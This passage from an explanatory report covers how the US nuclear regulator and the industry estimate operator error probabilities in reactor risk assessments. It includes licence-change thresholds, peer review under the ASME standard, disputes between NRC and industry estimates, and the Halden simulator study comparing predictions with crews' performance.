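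0.0001 × (0.5 − 0.01) = 0.000049, or 49 per million reactor-years.

| Operator's HEP | Increase in CDF, per million reactor-years | Total CDF, per million reactor-years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 54 | On the boundary of "very small" |
| 0.05 | 4 | 57 | Considered |
| 0.11 | 10 | 63 | On the upper boundary |
| 0.5 | 49 | 102 | Not normally considered |

The request would reach the upper boundary if the HEP were 0.11, only about twice the licensee's estimate. When practitioners tested Swain's handbook, their estimates for a single task differed by far more than a factor of two. Errors elsewhere in the model cancel out when the increase is calculated, but the operator's HEP accounts for almost all of the increase.

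The NRC asks licensees to compare mean values with the thresholds, which brings some of the uncertainty into the result. Analysts usually give error probabilities a lognormal distribution, which is skewed so that its mean is higher than its median. If the median is 0.05, an error factor of 5 gives a mean of about 0.08 and an increase of 7 per million. An error factor of 10 gives a mean of about 0.13 and an increase of 12 per million. An analyst who reports more uncertainty can therefore push the request over the threshold, which gives a licensee some reason to claim more certainty than it has.

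### What the NRC asks for besides the number

The licensee must give the NRC a list of the operator actions that affect its request, with their error probabilities, and identify the assumptions that could change the decision. It must then show that reasonable alternative assumptions would generally leave the result in the same region of the table. To test this, the analyst does a sensitivity study, changing an assumption and repeating the calculation. The NRC lists human performance modelling among the subjects on which opinions differ enough to need such a study.

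A reviewer cannot replace 0.05 with 0.5 without justification. Under the industry's PRA standard, an alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as that of the original assumption. A shorter estimate of the time available could qualify, since losing about ten minutes can raise the probability on Swain and Guttmann's diagnosis curve from 0.05 to 0.5. This definition keeps reviewers from challenging a licensee with an arbitrarily high number, but it also leaves errors that the whole profession has overlooked unchallenged.

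Defence in depth is meant to cover what the calculation leaves out, including unforeseen failures and uncertainty about how people will perform. Two of the NRC's seven considerations for it apply directly to the valve. One is that licensees should not rely too heavily on programmes such as training to make up for weaker equipment. The agency prefers engineered systems for safety functions and warns that reliance on a programme may be excessive when it replaces such a system. The imaginary plant's licensee is proposing something close to this, so the staff could object even if everyone agreed on an HEP of 0.05.

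The other is to "preserve sufficient defense against human errors". The licensee has to check whether the change creates a new human action that is important to a layer of defence but that the licensee cannot show to be highly reliable. It must also check whether the change makes existing errors much more likely by affecting performance shaping factors, such as mental demands or training. The review covers maintenance workers and other staff as well as operators. For example, an operator who has to watch the tank valve may have less attention for the pump, which could raise an HEP that the licensee has left unchanged in its model.

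The NRC gives no figure for high reliability, so a licensee might try to demonstrate it with the same HEP that the reviewer doubts, which would be circular. The check is independent only if the licensee provides other evidence, such as timed walk-throughs of the task or a clear alarm that prompts the crew to open the valve.

The principle of safety margins adds a more traditional test. If engineers calculate that the core stays covered as long as the valve opens within 30 minutes, and crews take 10 minutes in practice, the 20-minute margin is easy to see and does not depend on an error probability. The extra time would not help, however, if the crew never realised it had to act.

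Monitoring is difficult because the plant would need the valve only once in 10,000 years on average. The NRC accepts that a licensee often cannot measure performance under real accident conditions, and suggests using whatever comes closest, including training exercises. Even a few exercises could expose a very bad estimate. If the HEP were 0.5, the chance that ten crews would all open the valve is about one in 1,000. With an HEP of 0.05, the chance is about 60 percent. Ten successes would be strong evidence against 0.5, as long as the exercise was as confusing as the accident and the crews did not know what to expect. But ten successes would do little to distinguish 0.05 from 0.11, which is the difference that matters at the boundary.

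If doubt remains, the licensee can ask for less. It might keep the automatic signal for the fastest leaks, where the operator has the least time, or introduce the change in stages. The NRC recommends designing a change so that the main uncertainties no longer affect the decision. This often works better than a more elaborate estimate, because no one has to settle whether the HEP is 0.05 or 0.5.

The guide puts operator error estimates at the third level of acceptance, where their size counts but does not decide the matter alone. The NRC acknowledges that analysts have no method for calculating how an organisation's performance affects its plant's risk, a gap in the guide that the investigators of Three Mile Island would have recognised. A badly run company could therefore submit the same HEPs as a well-run one. The staff can consider inspection findings when a request comes close to a threshold,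 but this depends on their judgement.

### The regulator's own estimates

The NRC also produces operator error estimates itself. When its inspectors find a violation, its analysts calculate how much the problem raised the risk of core damage, and the agency grades the finding green, white, yellow or red, from least to most severe. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2017), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of an emergency pump that has been broken for six months. The analyst sets the pump's chance of working to zero and calculates how likely it was that an accident would begin during those six months and the backups would also fail.

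At the imaginary plant, the backup pump that an operator starts by hand would have been the only defence against a loss of cooling water during those six months. The chance of core damage in that period depends heavily on the operator:

| Operator's HEP | Chance of core damage in the six months |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 190 |

The emergency pump rarely fails in normal operation, so the human error probability (HEP) has a limited effect on the plant's total risk. But once the pump has broken, the same HEP can determine how serious the violation appears.

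For such cases, the NRC's analysts have a simplified method called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis). *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains the method's five steps. The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing alarms to simply deciding to act. The starting error probability for an action is 0.001, based on simple jobs such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Because few tasks in an accident are that simple, the analyst needs a reason for leaving out diagnosis.

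In the second step, the analyst rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst then adjusts the starting values to reflect these ratings in the third step, allows for dependence on earlier errors in the fourth, and applies a minimum in the fifth so that the result is not implausibly low.

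Much of the guidance is meant to prevent false precision and double counting. The time rating, for instance, compares the time available with the time the crew needs. The original method offered a more favourable rating for diagnosis if the crew had more than 30 minutes and at least as much time as they would normally need. An analyst could therefore lower the human error probability by raising an uncertain estimate from 29 minutes to 31. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts not to rely on such a fine distinction. They also warn that, because complex tasks take longer, an analyst who gives both time and complexity unfavourable ratings may be counting one problem twice.

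SPAR-H has two weaknesses that its standard worksheets do not remove. It starts from a human failure event already in the risk model, so it cannot reveal an error nobody has thought of. It also treats a factor as normal when the analyst has too little information to rate it, much like the unchecked assumption of average conditions that Camp and colleagues had described.

Other methods account for context in more detail. In *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*, Dawson (2007) compared SPAR-H with ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis). ATHEANA's users look for combinations of plant conditions and human factors that could make a wrong action seem right to the crew, and a group of experts then agrees on a probability. This method addresses the kind of error that destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island, but it requires a team of specialists. Dawson also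 examined EPRI's software, which combines five methods. He recommended a database of nuclear error rates and better documentation, so that others could trace how an analyst reached a result.

### The gap between industry and NRC estimates

Lochbaum found that the NRC and the industry get very different risk estimates for the same events, which should not happen if both can estimate risk reliably. He first compared their figures for 52 significant events between 1969 and 1979, which the NRC had covered in a 1982 report and the industry had evaluated separately. For the ten most serious, the industry's risk figures averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's. He then compared their figures for ten violations since 2000 that the NRC had graded yellow or red. The industry's figures averaged 12.7 percent of the NRC's, although both sides had decades more data and much better models by then.

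The closest match in the later group concerned the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, which the NRC cited in 2005 because workers had routinely emptied the pipes that supply water to the emergency cooling pumps. The industry's risk estimate was half the NRC's. Lochbaum compared the two sides' models to a speedometer that shows a tenth of the speed on a police radar. He also quoted a 1975 memo by Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had doubted whether anyone knew how to do the Reactor Safety Study: "You can make probabilistic numbers prove anything". Lochbaum concluded that the NRC should close the gap or stop using risk studies in this way.

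His own figures show more improvement than he acknowledges. The first ten events included the Three Mile Island accident, which both sides gave a 100 percent chance of core damage because it had already happened. For the other nine, the industry's figures averaged about 2 percent of the NRC's. On a fair comparison, the gap shrank from a factor of about fifty to about eight.

The choice of cases may also exaggerate the gap. The NRC rates a violation yellow or red when it calculates a high risk, so the sample leaves out cases where the NRC's figure was low. A difference in total risk also does not show how much of the disagreement concerns operators, or which side is right.

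Even so, the direction of the differences is hard to dismiss. The industry's figure was lower in all ten recent cases, but if the two sides were making honest and unrelated mistakes, it should sometimes have been higher. Licensees benefit from a low figure, and Kelly and Boring had warned that regulation creates a temptation to underestimate human error. Deliberate caution by the NRC could explain part of the gap, but Whaley and colleagues tell its analysts to estimate the available time realistically, without assuming a conservative margin.

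For licence changes, the NRC has a reasonable reply to Lochbaum, because the risk estimate is only one consideration under Regulatory Guide 1.174. A licensee whose estimate is eight times too low still has to satisfy the other four principles. The reply is less convincing for violations, where a disputed human error probability can affect the outcome more because, by Lochbaum's account, the calculated risk determines the colour of the finding.

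### Changes since 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives an 18-month deadline for the final versions, which falls in November 2026. The 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174 still appears to be in force, so the five principles and the thresholds have not changed yet. But the NRC has been giving risk estimates more weight elsewhere.

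In March 2026 the commissioners approved Part 53, a new and voluntary set of licensing rules for commercial reactors. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates, PRA largely complements other requirements under the older rules, but under Part 53 it is central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and to planning for emergencies and security. A mistaken HEP could therefore affect a new reactor's design before any crew has operated the reactor.

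The NRC is also extending risk-informed methods to changes that licensees make without prior NRC approval, which Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not cover. In a June notice, the NRC (2026) issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which accepts an industry method as an alternative to the existing criteria for such changes. If a change passes under this method, no NRC reviewer would examine the estimate beforehand. This is closer to the fourth level of acceptance, at which the regulator looks at an analysis only by exception.

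A larger proposal followed on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a package of 17 measures that includes more risk-informed alternatives to fixed requirements. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package would remove "unnecessary conservatism", and he expected the commissioners to review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027.

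The people who check the estimates are changing too. In March 2026, the NRC listed a planned rule to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the commissioners' independent advisers. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more posts. At a congressional hearing in May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. Regulatory Guide 1.174 leaves the staff to judge whether an alternative assumption is reasonable and whether a plant relies too much on its operators. A less experienced reviewer may be less likely to notice that a licensee's estimate of 0.05 could be 0.5.

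## Writing requirements for the analysis and having peers check it

When a licensee asks to replace an automatic signal with an operator action, an NRC reviewer can examine the one new HEP in reasonable detail. The plant's total CDF is harder to check because it depends on every other entry in the risk model, including many operator actions unrelated to the request. Most licensees had built their models for the plant examinations, and Camp and colleagues had criticised many of the HRAs in those examinations. The NRC had not certified the models, and its staff could not review a whole model in detail for every request, such as one to test a pump less often.

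The NRC staff needed a test of quality that a licensee could pass once and rely on for many requests. In July 2000 they described the minimum scope and features of an acceptable model to the commissioners. Regulatory Guide 1.200, *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2007), sets out the test, which combines a written standard with a review by outside practitioners. The agency first issued the guide for trial use in February 2004.

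### The standard and the people who write it

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the first edition of the standard on 5 April 2002. It covered accidents, other than fires, that begin inside a plant at full power. According to the foreword to ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), the American Nuclear Society issued separate standards for external hazards in 2003 and for fires in 2007, and the two societies merged all three in 2008. They revised the merged standard in 2009 and 2013 and rewrote much of it in 2022.

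The March 2024 edition mostly corrects wording and references. The committee expanded only two requirements, both on human reliability. In the 2003 text, the requirements with those numbers dealt with performance shaping factors and recovery actions, on which analysts have always had to use a lot of judgement.

The NRC influenced the text from early on. ASME issued its second set of amendments in December 2005, partly in response to the staff's objections and to lessons from five trial applications of Regulatory Guide 1.200.

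A joint committee of the two societies now maintains the standard under consensus rules, which call for a balance of interests and a public comment period. More than 200 people contribute to its work. The main committee's 2024 roster has 34 members, not counting contributing members, and 15 of them work for companies that operate or design reactors. Most of the others come from national laboratories, universities, consultancies and industry bodies, or sit as individuals. One works for the NRC. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis Committee in 1978, is also a member. The roster lists no affiliations with advocacy groups critical of nuclear power.

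### What the analysts have to do

In the version the NRC first reviewed, the human reliability part of the standard had nine main requirements, each with more detailed ones beneath it. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, published in April 2005, covers them in order.

Analysts begin with errors that people make before an accident. At the imaginary plant, a technician might close a valve to test the backup pump and forget to reopen it, and nobody would notice until the plant needed the pump. To find such errors, analysts read the procedures for testing, maintenance and calibration. They may then screen out an error (leave it out of the model) if something would reliably reveal or undo it, such as a functional test after the work, a second person with a written checklist, or a signal that reopens the valve automatically. They may not screen out an act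 that could disable several pieces of equipment at once, such as calibrating every water level sensor against the same faulty instrument. The NRC also warns analysts to revisit these decisions when they use the model for a new purpose, because a change to the plant can remove the check that justified leaving an error out.

For the errors that remain, analysts decide which equipment each one disables and estimate its probability. They then read the emergency procedures and talk through accidents with operators and trainers to identify what the crew must do once each accident sequence has begun. They must define each action, including the time available, the alarms or readings that prompt it, and where someone has to carry it out. The NRC wants these times to be specific to the plant unless the analysts can justify using times from another plant or an average one. It also advises against giving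 credit for heroic acts, such as entering an area of extreme radiation, or for actions that the crew has no procedure or training for.

The human error probability for a response has to cover diagnosis and execution, since a crew can misread the situation, or understand it correctly and still turn the wrong switch. Analysts usually start with pessimistic values and study the significant events in detail. The NRC's 2007 version of Regulatory Guide 1.200 defines an event as significant if it contributes more than 0.5 percent of the core damage frequency, or if that frequency would more than double when the failure is assumed to be certain.

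The operator's failure to start the backup pump meets both conditions. It contributes 19 percent of the imaginary plant's CDF of 53 per million reactor-years, and if the operator always failed, the CDF would be 1,040 per million, about twenty times as high. The second condition helps protect against optimistic HEPs. A licensee that set the HEP at 0.0001 would reduce the contribution to about 0.2 percent, but the CDF would still be 24 times as high if the operator always failed.

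Pessimistic values left in the model exaggerate the importance of some operator actions and make everything else look less important than it is.

Analysts must next consider dependence between failures. The NRC suggests looking for failures that involve the same crew members, happen close together in time, rely on the same readings or procedure steps, or could result from the same mistaken belief. Analysts can credit a recovery action only if it is plausible and feasible. The crew must have a clear cue, enough time and people, and equipment they can reach, and normally a procedure and training as well. Replacing a burnt-out motor does not count because it is a repair, and an analyst cannot estimate the chance that a repair will succeed without knowing what broke.

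Once the HEPs are complete, analysts compare them with one another, and the NRC suggests ranking them in a list. A simple action with a clear alarm and plenty of time should have a lower HEP than a hurried one that operators perform from memory. If crews are known to struggle with a task in the training simulator and its HEP is 0.001, the analysts should re-examine that value. Lastly, the documentation must be good enough for a knowledgeable reviewer to reproduce the analysis approximately.

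### Capability categories and the choice of method

Some uses of a model need more detail than others, so the early editions divided many requirements into three capability categories. For responses to an accident, Category I allowed pessimistic HEPs for every event, Category II required detailed study of the significant events, and Category III required detailed study of every event. The categories apply to individual requirements, so one model can be in Category II for its treatment of operators and in Category I for something else. In 2022 the committee abolished Category III, reasoning that Category II already required realism where risk was significant and that a standard of minimum requirements did not need to go further.

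No category prescribes a method, so an analyst can use Swain and Guttmann's handbook, a simplified worksheet or a panel of experts. This freedom was hard to avoid when specialists disagreed about which method was best. However, the NRC noted that the standard specifies what to do but not how to do it, so two teams can meet it with different assumptions and get different results. A reviewer can use the standard to establish whether a team dealt with the right issues, but it is much less help in judging how well.

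### One failure event in a peer review

Peer review of risk models began with the reactor owners' groups, associations of companies that run the same type of reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, turned their practice into written guidance. In August 2002 it also sent the NRC instructions for comparing existing reviews with the new standard.

In an invented review of the imaginary plant, the licensee brings in six people from other power companies, a reactor manufacturer and a consultancy, none of whom worked on its model. They read the documents beforehand and spend a week with the licensee's analysts. One of them, an HRA specialist, checks the model against the human reliability requirements. She chooses to examine the operator's failure to start the backup pump because it has a large effect on the CDF.

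The file gives a human error probability (HEP) of 0.01. The analysts assumed that the crew had 20 minutes and read the probability off Swain and Guttmann's diagnosis curve. The specialist asks where the 20 minutes came from and learns that engineers at a sister plant, whose reactor holds more water, calculated it. She then walks through the task with two operators and sees that the pump's switch sits in a row of similar ones, but the analysts made no allowance for an operator turning the wrong switch.

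She writes up both problems as findings, which are faults the licensee has to resolve before the model meets the requirement. For each one, she names the requirement, describes the evidence and explains why the fault matters. She does not propose an alternative HEP. The other reviewers discuss her findings and agree that the analysis does not yet meet the requirements on timing and execution.

The licensee's engineers redo the calculation for their own plant and get 16 minutes. On the curve, that gives a diagnosis failure probability of about 0.025. The analysts add 0.005 for execution, so the HEP becomes 0.03. The sequence now contributes

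0.1 × 0.01 × (0.03 + 0.003) = 0.000033, or 33 per million reactor-years,

and the plant's CDF rises from 53 to 73. The analysts also look for other actions with a borrowed time. The findings close when independent reviewers have examined the new work and agree that it meets the requirements. If the licensee had left them open, it would have had to explain in later requests to the NRC why they did not affect the result.

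How the licensee fixes the problem can determine whether the fix needs another peer review. Correcting an HEP within the same method is ordinary model maintenance, but switching to a different method may count as an upgrade, which needs its own peer review.

### How the NRC relies on the review

According to the NRC, a licensee's use of Regulatory Guide 1.200 will "obviate the need for an in-depth review of the base PRA". The agency's reviewers can then concentrate on the key assumptions and on any problems the peer reviewers found. Suppose the imaginary plant's licensee applies to remove the automatic signal from its tank valve. The NRC reviewer could read the finding about borrowed timing and, without rebuilding the plant's model, ask whether the HEP of 0.05 for opening the valve has the same fault.

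This puts most of a model's operator error estimates at the fourth level of acceptance, where the regulator examines them only by exception. The few that determine the outcome of a particular request stay at the third level, because the staff still consider their size and basis.

The guide is voluntary, and the standard's "requirements" are not law. In the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a working draft of the fourth revision, the staff reserve the right to look deeper into applications for new reactors, unusual requests and novel methods.

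The NRC also endorsed the standard with exceptions and clarifications. In the human reliability part, the staff had no objection to the first six of the nine main requirements and made modest additions to the other three. Analysts had to consider whether the plant had enough people to carry out all the actions a sequence required. They also had to take more care over dependence between a recovery action and earlier failures, and to justify claiming several recoveries in one sequence. The staff also pointed out that the documentation requirement was written for core damage and not for large early releases.

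The staff had more serious reservations about the industry's peer review guidance. A review under that guidance might not have recorded whether the HEPs covered both diagnosis and execution, which was one of the faults in the invented example. A licensee with an older review therefore had to check its own model for such gaps. The Nuclear Energy Institute revised its instructions in November 2006 to address the staff's objections.

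The NRC's endorsement can also lag well behind the standard. The third revision of the guide, issued in 2020, added newer documents on peer review, earthquakes and new methods. For most purposes, though, the NRC kept its endorsement of the 2009 edition of the standard, which the societies had already amended.

### The NRC's advice on good practice

The NRC wrote its 2005 guidance because the standard left so much to the analyst's judgment. Jain (2004), in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees*, told the agency's independent advisers that the guidance was meant to bring some consistency and quality to the analyses and the reviews of them. The NRC insisted that the guidance was not a standard and that analysts need not follow every practice every time. Some commenters still feared that it would become a requirement in practice.

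The NRC advised HRA specialists to work with engineers, operators and trainers, visit the places where people would act, and watch crews in the simulator. In the past, engineers had sometimes given a specialist a list of operator actions and asked for a probability for each. The NRC no longer considered this good practice, because nobody can judge an action properly without understanding the accident in which it takes place.

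The guidance also covered errors of commission, like the one at Three Mile Island, which neither the standard nor Regulatory Guide 1.200 dealt with explicitly. Some commenters thought such errors too unlikely to justify the effort. The NRC replied that they had contributed to serious accidents in the nuclear and other industries, and recommended including the important ones in future models. Analysts should at least check that a plant change does not create conditions that make such errors more likely. One warning sign is an action that operators would take based on a single instrument, with no other way to verify its reading. If the crew at the imaginary plant would shut down the emergency pump because one gauge showed plenty of water, a faulty gauge could lead them to damage the core while following their training.

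The agency's advisory committee had asked for guidance on organisational influences as well, but the NRC thought the research was not ready for it.

In September 2006 the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* compared ten methods and tools with the agency's advice on good practice, to address the familiar inconsistency between practitioners and between methods. The comparison covered what each method helped an analyst to do, what knowledge it was based on and where its numbers came from.

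The NRC found that a respectable method can still be wrong for the question. Its example is a method that derives every HEP from the time available, used in a case where the regulator needs to know why people might fail. Such a method could give the same HEP before and after a licensee rewrote a confusing procedure. The NRC did not offer its comparison of methods against the good practices as a set of acceptance criteria, and fitting those practices well does not show that a method predicts how crews behave.

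### The floor under combined errors

Some accident sequences lead to core damage only if people fail several times. Suppose that one such sequence at the imaginary plant begins once in ten years and that the crew must then fail at three tasks, each with an HEP of 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probability of all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The sequence would then happen 0.1 times per million reactor-years. Analysts usually drop sequences below a set frequency, so they might remove this one from the model before anyone asked whether one misunderstanding could cause all three failures.

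The NRC uses the same multiplication as a warning in its advice on rough first values for errors made before an accident. At that stage, it recommends a combined probability of at least 0.005 for these errors, and generally at least 0.05 for failures in responding to an accident. For finished estimates of responses, it suggests a combined probability of at least about 0.00001 for all the human failures in a sequence, which is ten times the figure for the three tasks if they are treated as independent. A summary table in the same guidance gives this limit as a range from 0.0001 to 0.00001, and the NRC notes that some combinations need a value above the minimum.

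The floor exists because people can fail together in ways that no analyst has modelled. The NRC gives a heart attack as an extreme example. The floor is a judgement about what an analyst can defend, not a measured rate, and an analyst may go below it with a good enough justification.

The next table compares the floor with different assumptions about dependence, using values from the same guidance for the second and third failures:

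| Assumption about the second and third failures | Probability of all three | Sequence, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.01 each | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Three times as likely, 0.03 each | 0.000009 | 0.9 |
| Floor applied to the independent result | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Ten times as likely, 0.1 each | 0.0001 | 10 |
| High dependence, 0.5 each | 0.0025 | 250 |

The floor has almost the same effect as assuming that each failure makes the next three times as likely, which the NRC places at the bottom of its range for low to moderate dependence. If the crew has misunderstood the accident, the last row may be closer to the truth, and the floor would understate the risk by a factor of 250. The floor rules out absurdly small numbers, but analysts still have to work out how the failures are connected.

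### How a review can go wrong

A model can meet every requirement and still contain a bad estimate. In the invented review, the specialist accepted a diagnosis failure probability of 0.025 because the analysts had read the curve correctly for the right time. But Swain and Guttmann based the curve on judgement. If real crews failed at this task one time in ten, the plant's CDF would be 143 per million reactor-years, not 73, and the review would still have no open findings. A reviewer who checks a model against the standard is also unlikely to object to a missing error of commission if the standard does not require the model to include it.

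Several of the practices described above give some protection. Comparing the HEPs can reveal an outlier, and watching crews in the simulator can show that an assumption was too optimistic. The sensitivity studies that the NRC requires for licence changes show whether a doubtful HEP could alter the decision. None of these practices establishes that the curve is right. That would take systematic comparisons between predicted and observed failures.

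Another weakness is that the reviewers have similar backgrounds. People from other power companies know how plants work and are well placed to spot a borrowed calculation. They also tend to have similar training, use the same methods and work for employers that benefit from low estimates. A reviewer may expect people from the company she is reviewing to examine her own model in a year or two. In 1978 the Lewis Committee complained that WASH-1400 had received too little competent peer review. The industry has since made such review routine, but nearly all the reviewers belong to the same profession.

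Reviewers must not have worked on the model, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Written findings also help, because an NRC reviewer can see what the team objected to and how the licensee responded. The strongest safeguard is probably the NRC's own risk models and analysts. The agency can compare its figures with the licensee's, and Lochbaum's ten violations show how far apart the two can be. The agency's recent staff losses could weaken this safeguard.

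A licensee might adopt a new method that produces lower HEPs than the one it replaced, and reviewers would have little experience to help them tell whether the lower values were more accurate or simply too low. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group wrote requirements for reviewing new methods, which the NRC endorsed in the third revision of its guide. In 2022 the ASME committee added a section on such methods to the standard. Reviewers can now examine a method's logic, data and limits separately from any one plant's use of it, and the NRC can do its own detailed review if it is not satisfied.

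A peer review cannot give a method a track record, but most of the established methods did not have much of one either when the NRC compared them in 2006. Their main advantage was that many analysts had used them, so reviewers knew where they tended to go wrong.

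## Testing the estimates against crews in simulators

Testing a method requires using it to predict how often crews will fail at a task, then watching crews attempt the task and comparing the results with the prediction. Researchers first did this on a large scale in an experiment that began in late 2006, eight years after the NRC started weighing operator error estimates in licence changes.

### Earlier checks

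Most earlier tests compared estimates with other estimates. In the 1980s the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, ran a benchmark exercise in which teams from several countries analysed the same operator tasks, much as users of Swain's handbook had done for Sandia. Such exercises show only how far analysts disagree. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* contrasts them with the later experiment, which compared the methods with simulator data.

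The NRC paid for one early comparison of the estimates with data. In 1987 Swain had published a shorter version of THERP, usually called ASEP after the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program, and analysts often used it in risk assessments. He described it as somewhat conservative, meaning its error probabilities should be too high. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (1995), by Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, tested this using the simulator examinations that licensed operators take to requalify. Examiners had graded individual operators on 4,071 critical tasks and failed them on 45, or 1.1 percent.

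The researchers had hoped to calculate separate failure rates for different kinds of task, but 45 failures were too few. Instead, experienced licence examiners used ASEP to estimate the HEP for a random sample of 162 tasks and for all 45 failed ones. On average the estimates were about twice the observed failure rate. The low estimates were roughly right, but the high ones were considerably too high. Gore and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that the estimates were no better than random numbers, at about the 1 percent level.

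This was a good result on the easier part of the problem. The researchers tested only the part of ASEP that applies after a correct diagnosis, so they could not have detected an error like the one at Three Mile Island. They had no data on whole crews, and they drew no conclusions about real accidents. The examiners who made the estimates had also spent years watching operators in simulators, an advantage that few analysts have.

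### An instruction to choose

On 8 November 2006 the commissioners gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards its instructions in a staff requirements memorandum, SRM-M061020. According to the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), the committee was to work with the staff and outside parties to evaluate the different models. It was then to propose either "a single model for agency use" or guidance on which models to use in which circumstances.

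Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, count about fifty methods worldwide and warn that differences between methods and between analysts could affect regulatory decisions. To choose a method on its merits, the NRC needed to know how well each one predicted what crews do. An experiment already under way in Norway could help measure this.

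### Fourteen crews at Halden

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme, has a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. Fourteen crews of licensed operators, all from the same power plant, each spent three days there. The NRC report *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes this work as the first major study to compare HRA predictions directly with crews' performance in the kinds of accident that risk models contain.

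Each crew faced two accidents, each in an easier and a harder version. In one, a tube broke in a steam generator, where hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water to make steam. The break let radioactive water leak into the steam side, so the crew had to find the damaged generator and isolate it. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to cool the reactor by feed and bleed.

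Thirteen teams of analysts from regulators, industry and research institutes produced 14 sets of predictions. The teams received descriptions of the accidents, the crews' training, the procedures and the displays. For each of 15 human failure events, they estimated an HEP and explained what they expected to cause the crews trouble. To prevent bias, the organisers did not tell the crews what accidents to expect, the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

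The clearest results came from tasks that some crews attempted with misleading or missing instrument readings. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) gives the number of crews that failed:

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the steam generator with the broken tube | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Order a valve closed to block a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
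| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The relief valve task resembled Three Mile Island. The valve was partly open, but the display showed it as closed to half of the crews. All seven of those crews failed, and the seven that saw a correct display all succeeded. If the display had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in that group would have been 1 in 3,432. A single HEP for "fails to block the leaking valve" would have been wrong for both groups.

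In the harder loss-of-water scenario, two of the three level gauges stuck above 12 percent while the steam generators emptied. The procedure told operators to start feed and bleed when two levels fell below 12 percent, so a crew that followed it literally would never have started. Most crews were busy trying to restore the water supply and did not question the gauges. Three of the ten crews succeeded, but two did so by accident because they had let the reactor pressure rise, which triggered a different instruction to start. Only the third noticed the faulty gauges in time. The official failure rate was 70 percent, but 90 percent of the crews had misjudged the situation or acted on the wrong grounds.

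The number of crews that failed the easier version of the first task is uncertain. The NRC's summary reports that all 14 succeeded, while the 2016 paper counts one failure. The discrepancy is small compared with the seven failures in the harder version, but the failure rate for the easier version is either zero or 7 percent, depending on which count is right.

### How the predictions compared

For each task, the organisers calculated a range of HEPs compatible with the number of failures, rather than treating the observed failure rate as the true HEP, and checked whether each prediction fell inside it. They gave more weight to whether a team had been too optimistic about the hardest tasks and whether it had ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. They paid most attention to the explanations, because 14 crews could reveal much more about why people fail than about how often.

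Even after the organisers set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the teams' remaining estimates for the same task differed by as much as a factor of 100 for the broken tube and about a factor of ten for the loss of water. A factor of 100 covers the whole range of HEPs in the first table on the imaginary plant. The spread may have been smaller for the loss of water because the teams had learned from discussing the crews' performance in the first accident before they made their second set of predictions. The methods may also have suited the loss of water better.

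Taken together, the teams correctly identified the hardest tasks but barely distinguished among the easier ones. Individual teams did less well, and some gave HEPs that differed by less than a factor of ten to tasks that no crew failed and tasks that most crews failed. Many also underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. Nearly every team gave at least a one in ten chance of failure for the feed and bleed task with faulty gauges, but many of these estimates were still too low to be compatible with seven failures in ten. These errors seem to have occurred mainly because analysts neglected the thinking a crew has to do while following a procedure, or identified a difficulty but did not allow for it in the HEP.

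At Halden, no method gave consistently high or low estimates, and a method that was cautious about one task could be optimistic about another. This matters for regulation because, as the NRC acknowledges, people often assume that a particular method will give cautious values and use it to screen out unimportant actions.

Some teams used methods in which analysts describe how a crew could go wrong before they estimate a probability, such as ATHEANA and MERMOS, the latter from the French electricity company EDF. These teams often anticipated what the crews did, but their HEPs were not reliably closer to the results. An analyst trying to improve a procedure would probably have learned more from these methods than from one that only rates stress and time, but they would have been less useful to a regulator who needed a figure to compare with a threshold.

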